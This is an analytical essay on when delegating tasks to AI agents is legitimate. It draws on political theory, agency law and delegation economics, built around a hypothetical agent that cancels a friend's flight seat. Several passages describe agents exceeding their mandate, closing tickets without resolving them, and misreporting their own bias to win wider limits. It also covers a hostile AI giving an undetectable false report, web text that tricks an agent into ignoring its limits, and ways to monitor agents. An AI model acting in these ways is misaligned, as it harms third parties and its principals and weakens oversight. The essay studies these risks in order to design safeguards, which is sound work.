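# Legitimate and Contestable Delegation to AI Agents: Authority, Accountability and Public Challenge

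## What it means for an AI agent to act for someone, and when that is legitimate

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on outside systems, such as websites, mailboxes and payment services. People and organisations use agents to book travel, buy goods, negotiate prices and file forms. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Delegation gives the agent power over the principal's money and reputation, and often over other people who share a booking, a contract or a queue with the principal. The question of legitimacy is whether anyone exercises that power rightfully. Scholars of politics, law and organisations asked the same question about officials and managers long before AI agents existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

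### Agents and assistants

Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, distinguishes "assistive" systems, which support a decision while the user keeps direct control of the action, from "agentic" systems, which act in the user's name by planning, using tools and adjusting as they go. Much of this work happens in the background while the user does something else.

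The UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). According to the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), an agent differs from the many assistants that can search the web because it uses what it finds inside a loop. It breaks a goal into subtasks, calls on other software to carry them out, takes in the result and plans again.

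The DRCF paper also sets out five levels of autonomy. A "tool" does only what its user asks in the moment. An "assistant" can plan a few steps and propose the next one, but leaves execution to the user. An "operator" completes a bounded job, such as an expense claim, once the user authorises it. A "collaborator" starts and coordinates work without constant prompts, but needs human approval for high-impact decisions. An "autonomous actor" manages resources and improves itself with little human help. In March 2026 the regulators described the top two levels as still largely theoretical.

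That judgement was soon out of date, because in September Meta released Muse, a personal agent for adults. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company as saying that once a person shares a goal, Muse draws up a plan and then "advances the work on its own", which can include filling out forms and negotiating. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) also describes the agent as proactive. On the regulators' scale, this sounds more like a collaborator than an operator.

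Millions of people have tried such agents, but agents still do very little of the shopping in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse in its first six weeks. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a quarter of them use it daily and that the most common use is shopping, with an average purchase of over $200. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey of 7,675 US adults from June, before Muse came out, in which only 8% used agentic AI. About 40% would hand over at least one everyday task, though no single task attracted more than about one respondent in eight. The firm that published the survey sells services to brands that want to appear in AI answers. *Top AI execs dissect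 the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an Accenture executive's estimate that agents made less than 1% of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday.

### The four parties

Suppose Ruth has booked flights for herself and five friends under a single booking reference. She tells her personal agent to move the trip to the following weekend and keep the extra cost down. The airline will move the booking only as a whole, and one friend, Karl, has the cheapest kind of ticket, which can't be changed or refunded. The agent cancels Karl's seat, moves the other five and tells Ruth that the trip is rebooked. Karl finds out from an automatic email. He has lost the price of his ticket, and he might have preferred to fly on the old date. Ruth authorised the task, but Karl had given the agent no authority to act for him.

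Four parties are involved. Ruth is the principal. The provider is the company that builds or supplies her agent, and its engineers chose the defaults that determine when the agent stops to ask. A deployer is an organisation that uses an agent to deal with customers, staff or the public. Here the deployer is the airline, if its own customer-service agent handled the change. Karl is an affected third party, someone who is affected by an agent's action but did not delegate it.

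One organisation can fill several of these roles. The DRCF describes how the insurer Allianz uses seven AI agents together to process a claim for spoiled food. Allianz is both principal and deployer, and the policyholder waiting for the money is the one affected. Agents acting for different parties can also deal with each other in one transaction. Osmonbekov reports that Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for how a consumer's agent deals with a business's agent. Under such an arrangement, Karl could lose his seat before anyone at the airline or among his friends had considered it.

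### Two senses of legitimacy

In its normative sense, legitimacy is the rightfulness of exercising power over or for others. Philosophers disagree about where that rightfulness comes from. One old answer is consent, and on that view Karl can object that he never gave it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued instead that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by deciding for themselves. A very good agent might earn some authority over its own principal in this way. It is harder to see how Ruth's agent could have earned any over Karl, because it never considered his reasons for flying.

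The sociological sense of legitimacy concerns what people believe. Max Weber, who made this sense standard in the social sciences, held that rule is legitimate when those subject to it believe it is valid, whether out of tradition, devotion to an exceptional leader or trust in properly enacted rules. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) applies this sense to AI, drawing on the political theorist David Beetham. But in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), Beetham objected to Weber's version, arguing that power is legitimate if it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not because people believe it is legitimate. On his account, an investigator should check whether the powerful keep to the rules, whether shared beliefs support those rules, and whether people do anything that expresses consent. A poll showing that users are content with an AI agent would therefore not be enough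 to establish its legitimacy for Beetham, though it would be on a crude reading of Weber.

An arrangement can be legitimate in one of these two senses without being legitimate in the other. Under coverture, a doctrine of English common law, a husband controlled most of his wife's property and she could make few contracts of her own. This was wrong, yet well into the nineteenth century much of English society, including many wives, accepted it as the proper order of things. Conversely, the US Supreme Court was right to hold racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional in 1954, but about a hundred southern members of Congress later signed a manifesto calling the decision an abuse of judicial power, and many of their white constituents, who had to live under the ruling, agreed.

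Abiri's main concern is a version of the second case. AI developers use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the right objectives safely. Abiri argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, because legitimacy depends on who has the right to set those objectives and whether the people who live with the results accept that right.

The idea of political legitimacy is hard to apply to a single cancelled plane seat. Weber had states in mind, and Ruth's agent does not govern Karl. If Ruth had cancelled the seat herself, most people would just call it inconsiderate. The idea applies more clearly once millions of people use the same product, because the provider's choice about whether an agent must ask before cancelling someone else's seat then works as a rule for everyone who shares a booking with a user, and none of those people had a say in it. Abiri makes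 the same observation about social media and search firms, private companies whose power people experience as close to public.

### Good outcomes and fair procedure

A decision can be legitimate because of its results. On this view, people have enough reason to accept an agent's decisions if it gets good deals and rarely errs. Procedural legitimacy depends on how the decision was made, whatever the outcome. Suppose an agent cancelled Karl's flight without asking him, and he had the flu and would have missed it anyway. The cancellation did him no harm, but he could still fairly say that someone should have asked him.

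Abiri uses social media as evidence that good results are not enough to make authority legitimate. The platforms widened access, made it easier to speak and organise, and spread information faster than any earlier medium. Yet the public came to question why a handful of firms should set the conditions of online speech, and the firms faced the prospect of losing users and of tighter regulation. The example shows that usefulness on a very large scale did not settle whether the firms' authority was legitimate. It cannot show how the public would have treated a platform with only good effects, because many critics also objected to results such as harassment and falsehood.

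The psychologist Tom Tyler did the best-known work on what makes a procedure seem fair. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) Tyler surveyed 1,575 residents of Chicago about the police and the courts and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who had dealt with these authorities cared about winning, but the fairness of their treatment did more to shape their view of the authority. Tyler's later writing on the courts names four elements of fair procedure:

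- **Voice:** people can give their side before the decision falls.
- **Neutrality:** the decision-maker applies rules consistently, without bias, and lets people see that this is so.
- **Respect:** the decision-maker treats people with dignity and takes their rights seriously.
- **Trustworthy motives:** people can believe that the decision-maker sincerely wants to do right by them.

Karl had no voice, and an automatic email shows little respect. He could reasonably expect neutrality from the airline, but it would be strange to expect it from an agent whose job is to take Ruth's side. The fourth element, trustworthy motives, is harder to apply. Tyler's respondents could meet a police officer face to face and judge what the officer wanted. Karl has no good way to judge an AI agent's motives, if it has any. He will probably look instead to the motives of Ruth, who meant no harm, or of the provider,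 about which he knows nothing. Experiments have since tested how far Tyler's findings apply to decisions by machines.

The psychologist Robert MacCoun warned that a procedure that only looks fair can lead people to accept results they ought to resist. Even a fair procedure does not explain why this particular decision-maker gets to decide. Abiri's example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews some of the company's decisions on what users may post. The board's reasoned opinions can make content moderation less arbitrary, but they cannot establish why Meta should hold such power over public speech. Ruth's agent could have sent Karl a courteous message, heard him out and weighed his case by a consistent rule, and he could still have asked what right it had to decide about his seat.

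### Accountability and contestability

Discussions of AI use "accountability" loosely, often to mean good behaviour in general. In 2007 Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave it a narrower definition that has become standard. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these are required. A company that publishes a yearly report on its agents but answers no questions about it is not accountable in this sense, because no forum can question it.

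The definition requires naming the actor and the forum, and neither is obvious with AI agents. Ruth's agent can produce an explanation, but no court can fine it and it has no reputation among Karl's friends to lose. So the actor must be Ruth, the provider or the airline, and each can blame one of the others. Ruth never mentioned cancelling anything, the provider built a general product, and the airline carried out a valid instruction. Scholars of government call this the problem of many hands. Karl has several forums of uneven strength. He can reproach Ruth, complain to the airline, go to a small-claims court or write to a regulator. Only Ruth is certain to answer him, and she may know the least about what happened.

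Contestability is the practical ability to challenge an action or a rule and obtain review and remedy. People often confuse it with transparency, which is the ability to see what happened and why. If the email to Karl set out every step the agent took and the fare rule that applied, but came from an address that accepts no replies, the cancellation would be transparent and he could still do nothing about it. A complaints line is also of little use to a customer who cannot find out what to complain about. The DRCF gives the example of an agent that denies a refund, which a customer may find hard to contest if nobody can reconstruct how the agent reached its decision. Speed makes contesting harder still, because an agent can compare offers, accept the terms and pay almost at once, leaving no time to object before the money has gone.

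### Mateescu's five conditions

Mateescu combines several of these ideas into five conditions for legitimate delegation. They come from research on automation and on organisations, where a principal gives up some control in return for expertise and must then supervise someone who knows more about the job.

The first condition is authorisation. Users must decide what they delegate and on what terms, and must be able to suspend or revoke the delegation. Merely using a product or accepting a platform's general conditions does not count as authorisation. The second is bounded scope, which means the agent has clear limits, such as a spending cap or a class of decisions on which it must ask the user first. The third is intelligible oversight. Users must be able to work out what the agent did, under which authority and for what purpose, but they need not understand the model's inner workings. The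 fourth is contestability, which is needed because an agent can follow its instructions faithfully and still produce a result that its user, who knows more about the circumstances, finds wrong. The last is the preservation of practical human capacities, so that people can still supervise and judge the work after years of delegation.

Mateescu keeps the third and fourth conditions apart, much as transparency and contestability differ above. Activity logs and explanations serve oversight, whereas contestability needs override controls, ways to undo an action, and appeals. Each condition also comes with a question for assessors. Here the questions meet the case of the group trip:

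| Condition | Mateescu's question, in brief | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Can users choose what they delegate, and change it? | Yes. She set the task and could have called it off. | Nobody asked him. |
| Bounded scope | Does the agent's authority have clear limits? | Partly. She gave a date and a concern about cost, and did not mention cancellations. | A bar on cancelling other people's seats would have saved his. |
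| Intelligible oversight | Can users reconstruct what the agent did and why? | Yes, if the agent keeps a log. | He has one automatic email. |
| Contestability | Can users interrupt, challenge or reverse the action? | She could have interrupted it. The fare rules prevent a reversal. | He has no channel to the agent or its provider. |
| Human capacities | Do users keep the chance to supervise and judge? | One trip will not tell. | The question does not arise. |

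The framework is a proposal, and Mateescu has not tested it on people who use agents. The paper applies it to one product, Microsoft's Copilot Actions, and leaves the last condition open even there. It is still a good checklist for Ruth's side of the matter. Using it would have exposed the missing limit on cancellations, which started the trouble.

It does very little for Karl. Mateescu equates legitimate delegation with delegation compatible with human agency, and always means the user's agency. Four of the five questions in the table are about users. The other, bounded scope, might protect Karl, but only if Ruth or the provider happened to think of people like him when they set the limits.

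Replacing "users" with "everyone affected" makes sense for oversight and contestability, since Karl should be able to learn what happened and challenge it, but it does not work for authorisation. If an agent needed the consent of everyone it might disadvantage, it could never buy the last ticket on a flight, because some stranger will find the flight full. A human travel agent could not buy it under that rule either. Karl differs from the stranger because he already held a ticket and the agent took it away. A workable condition would probably require consent, or some other sound authority, before an agent removes what a person already has, and require less where someone only loses a chance.

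Regulators have also focused mostly on consumers so far. In November 2026 the four UK regulators sent ministers a joint letter about personal agents, setting out what they expect of firms that bring them to market (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, welcomed the letter but remarked that it aims to prevent harm to consumers, in line with the regulators' duties, and that citizens who use public services are not its main concern. Karl is at least a customer of the airline, whereas a patient who loses a hospital appointment because somebody else's agent got to the booking system first has no contract with anyone involved.

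## How much discretion to hand over, and which decisions to keep

Ruth could have saved Karl's seat by telling her agent exactly which flights to choose and which bookings to leave alone, but working out those instructions would have been most of the job. An agent is useful because it makes some choices without asking. The range of those choices is its discretion, and economists have studied for about fifty years how wide a principal should make it.

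### What a principal gains and risks

People delegate because someone else is more knowledgeable or capable. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) points out that delegating often makes sense even when the other party's aims differ from ours. Clients hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and patients rely on doctors who spend less time on their case than the patients would like. The advisers' and doctors' competence makes up for the difference in aims.

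Michael Jensen and William Meckling's standard 1976 account defines "agency costs" as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the remaining loss from decisions the principal would not have made. Human agents cause these costs partly by preferring leisure, perks or a bigger department. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats an AI agent as having no such interests, but finds that its decisions still diverge from the principal's. Principals can't write down everything they want, so an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" may close customers' requests without resolving them. An agent also acts on material its principal never sees, such as a seller's web page, and may accept claims the principal would have dismissed.

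In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) is less sure that AI agents have no interests, citing limited but growing evidence that some pursue their own. But how much discretion an agent should have depends more on the size and direction of its bias than on the cause.

Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, without saying which platform, which customers or what kind of marketing. The common law of agency, which governs people who act for others, treats such gaps as unavoidable. It requires agents to interpret their instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask for clarification, but each question returns part of the work to the principal. Kolt also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that an AI system will often set anything its user cared about but "forgot to mention" to an extreme value.

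### The standard model of optimal delegation

Bengt Holmström set out the basic model in 1977. A principal decides in advance which actions to permit, and an agent who is better informed but biased picks its favourite among them. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) describes the problem as one in which the principal can't commit to payments that depend on what the agent does, so the set of permitted actions is the only control. This fits Ruth's situation, since she can't offer her agent a bonus.

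Suppose Ruth now asks the agent to find a hotel for the new weekend. The right amount to spend depends on things she doesn't know but the agent will find out, such as how bad the cheap places are. Call this amount t, in thousands of pounds, and suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 (a friend has a spare room) and 1. If the agent spends a, Ruth's loss is (a − t)², so an error of £200 is four times as bad as an error of £100, and overspending is as bad as underspending by the same amount. The agent leans towards nicer hotels than she needs, so it aims for t + b, where b is its bias.

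If Ruth sets no limit, the agent always overspends by b and her loss is b². If she allows no discretion and sets the sum herself, her best choice is the midpoint, £500. Her expected loss is then the variance of t, 1/12 or about 0.083, because her choice uses nothing the agent could have found out.

An upper limit, c, lies between these two arrangements. When t is below c − b, the limit does not bind. The agent spends t + b and Ruth loses b². When t is above c − b, the agent would like to spend more than c and has to stop there, so she loses (c − t)². Adding up over all values of t gives the expected loss:

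L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

As the limit c rises, the expected loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². This rate is negative when c is below 1 − b and positive when c is above it, so the best limit is c = 1 − b. The expected loss at that limit is b² − (4/3)b³.

The result holds for b up to 1/2. At that point the limit is £500, the agent spends exactly £500 whatever it learns, and the loss is back to 1/12. If the agent is even more biased, Ruth gains nothing by delegating instead of choosing the sum herself.

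Ruth could also set a more complicated rule, such as forbidding a band of prices in the middle. Holmström proved that in this setting no rule does better than an unbroken interval of permitted actions. Alonso and Matouschek extended the analysis to more general preferences and showed that an interval is still best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

If the agent leans £250 high (b = 0.25), the best limit is £750. The table compares this limit with some alternatives and also gives each loss in pounds, as a typical error (the square root of the expected loss).

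| Arrangement | Expected loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth fixes the sum at £500 | 0.083 | £289 |
| Limit of £500 | 0.063 | £250 |
| Limit of £750 | 0.042 | £204 |
| Limit of £1,000 | 0.052 | £228 |
| No limit | 0.063 | £250 |

A £500 limit is no better than no limit, because it so often stops the agent from paying for a hotel that Ruth needs. A £1,000 limit helps, because the right amount is never higher than that and the agent would otherwise sometimes spend up to £1,250.

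For a more general version of the model, *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) states that the limit should be the decision the principal would choose if she knew only that the limit binds. Here it binds whenever the right amount is £500 or more, and the average right amount in those cases is £750. The limit does not prevent overspending on small purchases. If a £200 hotel would do, the agent still books one for £450, and Ruth may never notice.

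As b rises from 0 to 1/2, the best limit falls from £1,000 to £500. This is what political scientists call the ally principle, that an agent should have more discretion the closer its aims are to the principal's. The rule is good but has exceptions. When an agent must make an effort to learn the facts, as in the case Ball and Gao study, a principal may prefer a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. The best set of permitted decisions can even exclude the one the agent would make without investigating, along with those close to it, because this makes staying ignorant worse for the agent. This works only if the agent has a reason to limit its effort. An AI agent doesn't tire, but a longer search uses computing power that somebody pays for, and a provider could build an agent that economises on it.

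### An agent whose bias nobody knows

The calculation above assumed that Ruth knows her agent leans £250 high. Herrmann and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic for AI systems. Ruth has little evidence for estimating the lean, and it may change when the provider updates the product.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, keep Holmström's set-up but make the bias uncertain. They describe the limit as one on spending, tool use or authorisation. They find that, as long as the bias never points downwards and is not too large, the best arrangement is still a single limit, now at 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. Uncertainty lowers the limit because squaring gives larger possible biases extra weight.

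Suppose Ruth's agent is equally likely to have no bias or an upward bias of £500. The average bias is still £250, but the best limit falls from £750 to about £646. Ruth's expected loss is 0.054 with that limit, 0.083 if she names a sum herself, and 0.125 if she sets no limit. The agent is therefore worth using, but only with a limit.

In this model, Ruth gains nothing by asking the agent how biased it is and setting the limit by its answer. She would give a more biased agent a tighter limit, so an agent that wanted more room would claim to have no bias. Bergemann and colleagues prove that letting the agent's report determine which limit it gets from a menu is no better than setting the single limit. She does better with evidence that doesn't come from the agent's own account. If she could find out which of the two agents she had, she would give the unbiased one no limit and the biased one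 a £500 limit, and her expected loss would fall to 0.042.

Bergemann and colleagues describe their examples as deliberately stylised, and a single number is a poor summary of an AI agent's aims. An agent might spend little on flights but freely on hotels. Herrmann and colleagues therefore distinguish "universal" delegation, where the principal would trust the agent with any decision, from delegation in a particular context. Universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment. If the principal learned everything about the agent's beliefs and aims, she would have to come to share its preferences between any two options.

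Delegation in one context can make sense with much less agreement. In one example, the principal thinks rain is as likely as not and must accept or refuse a bet on it. The agent puts the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She believes the agent is far too timid, and that rain is certain when the forecast is 60% and impossible when it is 40%. She should still let the agent choose, whatever odds the bet offers, because its errors never leave her worse off than acting on her own guess would. It will sometimes refuse a bet that she would have accepted if she had known its forecast.

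An agent's wider reach can also change which decisions come up. Ruth would probably never have had to decide whether to cancel Karl's seat, because she would have rung him before she got that far into the airline's booking system. Herrmann and colleagues show that a principal has to compare how well the agent would handle the problems it will meet with how well she would handle the problems she would meet herself, which may be quite different.

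Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a harsher possibility, in which the AI system has either the same aims as the principal or the opposite ones. In their medical example, a risky treatment helps 40% of patients. The system's designer scores 1 for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating one who does not, and scores 0 for leaving a patient untreated. Without further information, the designer does best by treating nobody, for a score of 0. The designer then gives the AI a fact about each patient that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks the AI how that fact relates to the need for treatment.

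If the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this truthfully, the average score is 0.4. A hostile AI could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. That matches the known average of 40%, so the designer can't detect the lie. The designer then treats the whole larger group, none of whom benefit, and the average score is −0.6.

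Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting the information the AI receives. If the designer reveals only a fact that picks out a rare group, say 1% of patients in a population where few need treatment, the AI can cause at most that 1% to receive the wrong treatment. This is a guide to the worst case, in which the AI tries to do harm, and few people expect that of their travel agent. An agent's power still depends on the information it can access as well as the actions it may take, so one with access to a single booking can do less damage than one with access to Ruth's whole mailbox.

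The hotel problem is also simpler than most tasks, because all the possible actions can be ranked on one scale, from cheap to expensive. An agent that rearranges a trip chooses dates, airlines, fare conditions and whose seats to give up. A spending limit controls only the price, and may push the agent to save money at the expense of everything else. Cancelling Karl's seat cost Ruth little, so no spending limit would have stopped it. Cancelling a friend's ticket and choosing an aisle seat can't be ranked on any obvious scale. For actions like these, Ruth needs a list of things the agent may not do, or may not do without asking.

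The formula also leaves out Karl's losses. The best limit minimises Ruth's loss alone, so £750 is right only in the sense that it serves her. She could count his losses as her own, as a good friend would, but nothing in the model requires her to.

### Who decides when a person signs

Even if the agent must ask Ruth before it spends more than £750, she may not control the bigger decisions. Aghion and Tirole (1997) showed why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which separates "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over the decision.

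In their model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, which all look alike until somebody investigates. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, which depends on her effort, and the subordinate learns with probability e. He then recommends the project he likes best. The boss picks her own favourite if she knows what the projects are worth, and otherwise approves his recommendation. She is right to approve it, because choosing blindly could leave her with a terrible project, while the one he prefers will probably do her some good.

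The subordinate therefore makes the real choice with probability (1 − E)e. If Ruth examines one in ten proposals closely enough to judge for herself, and her agent has done its research nine times in ten, the agent decides in 81% of cases, although nothing happens without her approval. Her loss depends on how far the agent's aims overlap with hers, so the ally principle applies to approvals too.

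Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency both shift real authority to the subordinate. An overloaded boss "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects". AI agents make both conditions worse, since one person can run several and each works faster than the person can read. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many agents a human expert can oversee reliably without too much fatigue.

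AI agents make it easier to keep control in one respect. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a major reason for giving up formal authority is to encourage initiative, because subordinates who expect the boss to overrule them put less work into finding good projects. An AI agent probably won't put in less effort because Ruth might say no. She therefore gives up less by keeping the last word than someone managing people would, provided she has time to use it.

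A person who signs may also see only the options that the agent shows. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the right to sign. If Ruth's agent had stopped for approval and offered her two plans, either paying £900 for six new tickets or dropping Karl's seat and paying £60, she might well have chosen the second. If she was approving the request between two meetings, she would not have thought of a third plan, which was to ring Karl before doing anything. A checkpoint (a pause for approval before a consequential action) would have protected Karl only if the agent had shown her that plan, or at least what he would lose.

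Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, also tested how far organisations can change the recommendations of the systems they buy. Park gave 20 business scenarios, each with two options, to OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before Meta trained it towards values such as safety and honesty and one from after. The trained Llama was much less likely than the untrained one to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. GPT and Claude were about as rigid as the trained Llama or more so. The training also changed whose interests Llama put first when Park asked it to rank stakeholders.

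Park calls the result "stacked delegation". A company delegates judgement to a system whose limits another company has already set, and better prompts can't change those limits. Some of this rigidity is desirable, because the same training stops the system from recommending dangerous or dishonest things. Park had no untrained versions of the commercial models to compare them with, so the evidence that training made them rigid is indirect. Still, the provider may hold some of the real authority over Ruth's trip, because it chose what the agent treats as a reasonable option before she gave it a task.

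### Police patrols and fire alarms

Anyone who wants to adjust an agent's discretion needs to know how the agent has used it so far. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the US Congress learns this about federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators routinely inspect agencies for problems, whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give affected people and groups ways to complain, and act when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that relying on fire alarms was an efficient choice, because the people affected by a decision do most of the monitoring. Many scholars had previously taken the scarcity of patrols as a sign that Congress neglected oversight.

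Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) adds a less flattering explanation from the political scientist Morris Fiorina. Patrols take time and effort and win few votes, whereas responding to a fire alarm makes headlines. People who use AI agents have a similar reason to avoid patrols. Ruth bought her agent to save time, and spending an evening reading its records would use up much of the time she had saved.

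Alarms work well when an agent does one person serious and obvious harm, but badly when the harm is small, spread out or invisible. Karl knew at once that he had lost his seat. If the agent books Ruth a £450 hotel when a £200 one would have done, she enjoys her weekend and doesn't complain. If the agents of a million users do the same, £250 million is wasted and there is still no alarm. A patrol that compared prices across thousands of bookings would find the pattern quickly. It would also give an estimate of b, which Ruth needs to set her limit and has no good way of learning from her own few purchases.

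The two kinds of oversight therefore suit different faults, and relying on complaints alone will tend to miss biases that please the principal. Software can make patrols less work than they were for Congress, because it can read every record. But Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring can keep up with agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people can't interpret. If another AI system reads the records, somebody has to decide how far to trust that system.

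Both methods usually find the problem after the action. That is good enough for an overpriced hotel booking with free cancellation, but no inspection or complaint could have got Karl's seat back. The harder an action is to undo, the stronger the case for having a person decide on it beforehand.

### What a principal should keep

Legislatures have long argued about what they may hand over to experts. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for lessons in US administrative law, which controls federal agencies. Caputo asks a narrower question than Ruth does, about when people who govern AI should leave part of that work to AI systems. But most AI agents share the features of agencies that make the comparison attractive. An agency knows more about its field than the legislature that created it or the courts that review it, and it may drift from its intended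 purpose.

The broadest of Caputo's five lessons is that such a relationship can work. Congress could not do the agencies' work itself without ceasing to be a representative legislature, so it makes sense to rely on their expertise. It also makes sense to keep adjusting how much discretion they have. In 2024, for example, the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes that give them power.

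Caputo also draws on two rules about how Congress delegates power. Since a 1928 case, Congress has had to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its action. On "major questions" of great importance, Congress must be extremely explicit about what it is delegating. By analogy, Caputo suggests that people might set critical risk thresholds and the rules for autonomous AI in the military themselves, or at least closely direct how they are set.

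The intelligible-principle test would rule out an instruction that said only "sort out my life", but it would not have helped Karl. "Move the trip to next weekend and keep the extra cost down" states an aim and a standard, and American courts have accepted much looser wording, including an instruction to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

The major-questions rule is more useful because it treats silence about a major decision as withholding authority. Under an equivalent rule, Ruth's agent could not have cancelled a friend's seat without her explicit permission, even if cancelling served her stated aims. It is hard to say in advance what counts as major. Judges and lawyers argue about this in important cases, and an agent can't wait for them to resolve it. A provider would have to write a list, perhaps covering cancellations that affect other people,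 long contracts and the disclosure of medical records. Agents would ask for permission more often, and users would find some of the requests tiresome.

Caputo also argues that procedure can make up for a lack of understanding. Judges who can't tell whether an agency has set the right limit for a chemical can still check that it considered the evidence and gave its real reasons, not ones it thought of afterwards. Caputo wants the public to help make the rules for AI, as it does when agencies propose regulations. The demand for real reasons is hard to apply to AI. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings and written reasoning could eventually tell us more about AI than we can learn about human officials. Kolt notes that scientists have not settled whether AI agents accurately report what they "know". Until they do, an agent's stated reasons can show that an action was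 defensible but not why the agent took it.

Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law does not fit many of the problems of governing AI. The comparison is weakest on the decision-maker's mandate, staff and oversight by courts. A government agency's mandate is set out in a statute that took months of debate, whereas Ruth typed her agent's mandate in a few seconds. The agency's staff have professional standards and careers to protect, and some will object to an unlawful order or tell a journalist about it. Copies of one AI agent share the same blind spots and cannot resign. Courts can cancel what a government agency did. Karl could perhaps sue Ruth or the airline, but no court reviews her agent's decisions as such.

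These differences are a reason to give AI agents less discretion than an equally expert agency would have, at least until they are subject to comparable checks. They also weaken one of Caputo's own proposals, in which an AI system works out when a company should run a full safety evaluation and an accountable person accepts or rejects its conclusion. On Aghion and Tirole's account, that person has real authority only if they or another human can examine the AI's conclusion independently.

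The right to delegate a power also depends on where it comes from. The usual argument against letting Congress delegate freely is that the people gave its power to Congress, not to whomever Congress might choose. Ruth's money is her own, so if she wants to let an agent waste it, that is mostly her business. But her friends trusted her to make the group booking, and they did not agree to let her pass the job to a machine with full discretion. People hold many powers in this way, as parents, trustees, doctors or officials, and they have less right to delegate them than someone who is spending her own money.

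Some decisions should stay with a person however good AI agents become. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets other people make many decisions for adults who can no longer decide for themselves, but it does not let anyone vote for them or consent to marriage or sex on their behalf. A close relative might predict perfectly what the person would choose, but in these matters the choice has to be the person's own.

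Ruth should also set the agent's limits herself. An agent may have good reasons to suggest a higher spending limit, but Bergemann and colleagues' result about menus implies that a biased agent would make the same suggestion, so Ruth learns very little from the request. She should look at what the agent has bought.

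## Granting, limiting and withdrawing authority

Ruth has set a £750 limit for the hotel and a rule that her agent must never give up a friend's seat without asking. If she only types these instructions into a chat window, only the agent receives them, so the airline and the hotel can't tell that the limits exist. The agent may also misread them, or text on a web page may trick it into ignoring them. Her mandate (the authority she gives the agent, with its purpose, limits, duration and conditions) is much safer if someone other than the agent can check it.

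### Who is acting, and for whom

The easiest way to let an agent use an account is to log in and let it work in that session. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that worked through a web browser, stored its users' logins as cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise a returning visitor. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, call this insecure and point out that it makes revoking access, controlling permissions and checking afterwards what the agent did hard for users. Anything such an agent does looks to an airline as if Ruth did it herself.

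Ordinary software has a better method, OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "allow this app to see your calendar" screens. It lets Ruth permit a calendar service to read her itinerary from an airline. The service receives a token, a file that shows what it may do. But OAuth is designed for cases where a person is present to consent and the permission passes only once, from one program to one service. According to *AI Identity* (2026), using it unchanged for AI agents leads either to impersonation, in which the agent reuses the user's own token, or to keys that permit far too much. A newer variant, the "on-behalf-of" token, records the user and the agent in separate fields.

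South and colleagues build a fuller scheme out of the same parts. As an earlier version of their paper, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), describes it, Ruth first logs in with an identity provider such as Google. She then registers her agent there, or the company that supplies it does so in the background. Finally she issues a delegation token, which sets the terms. The agent can then present three tokens:

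| Token | What it contains | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Information about Ruth, as in an ordinary login | The identity provider signs it |
| Agent-ID token | An identifier for the agent, and possibly its capabilities, known limitations and links to other systems | Ruth, as owner, controls the agent's keys, and the identity provider can confirm the details |
| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, the goal, the limits, an expiry time and an address for checking whether Ruth has revoked it | Ruth signs it |

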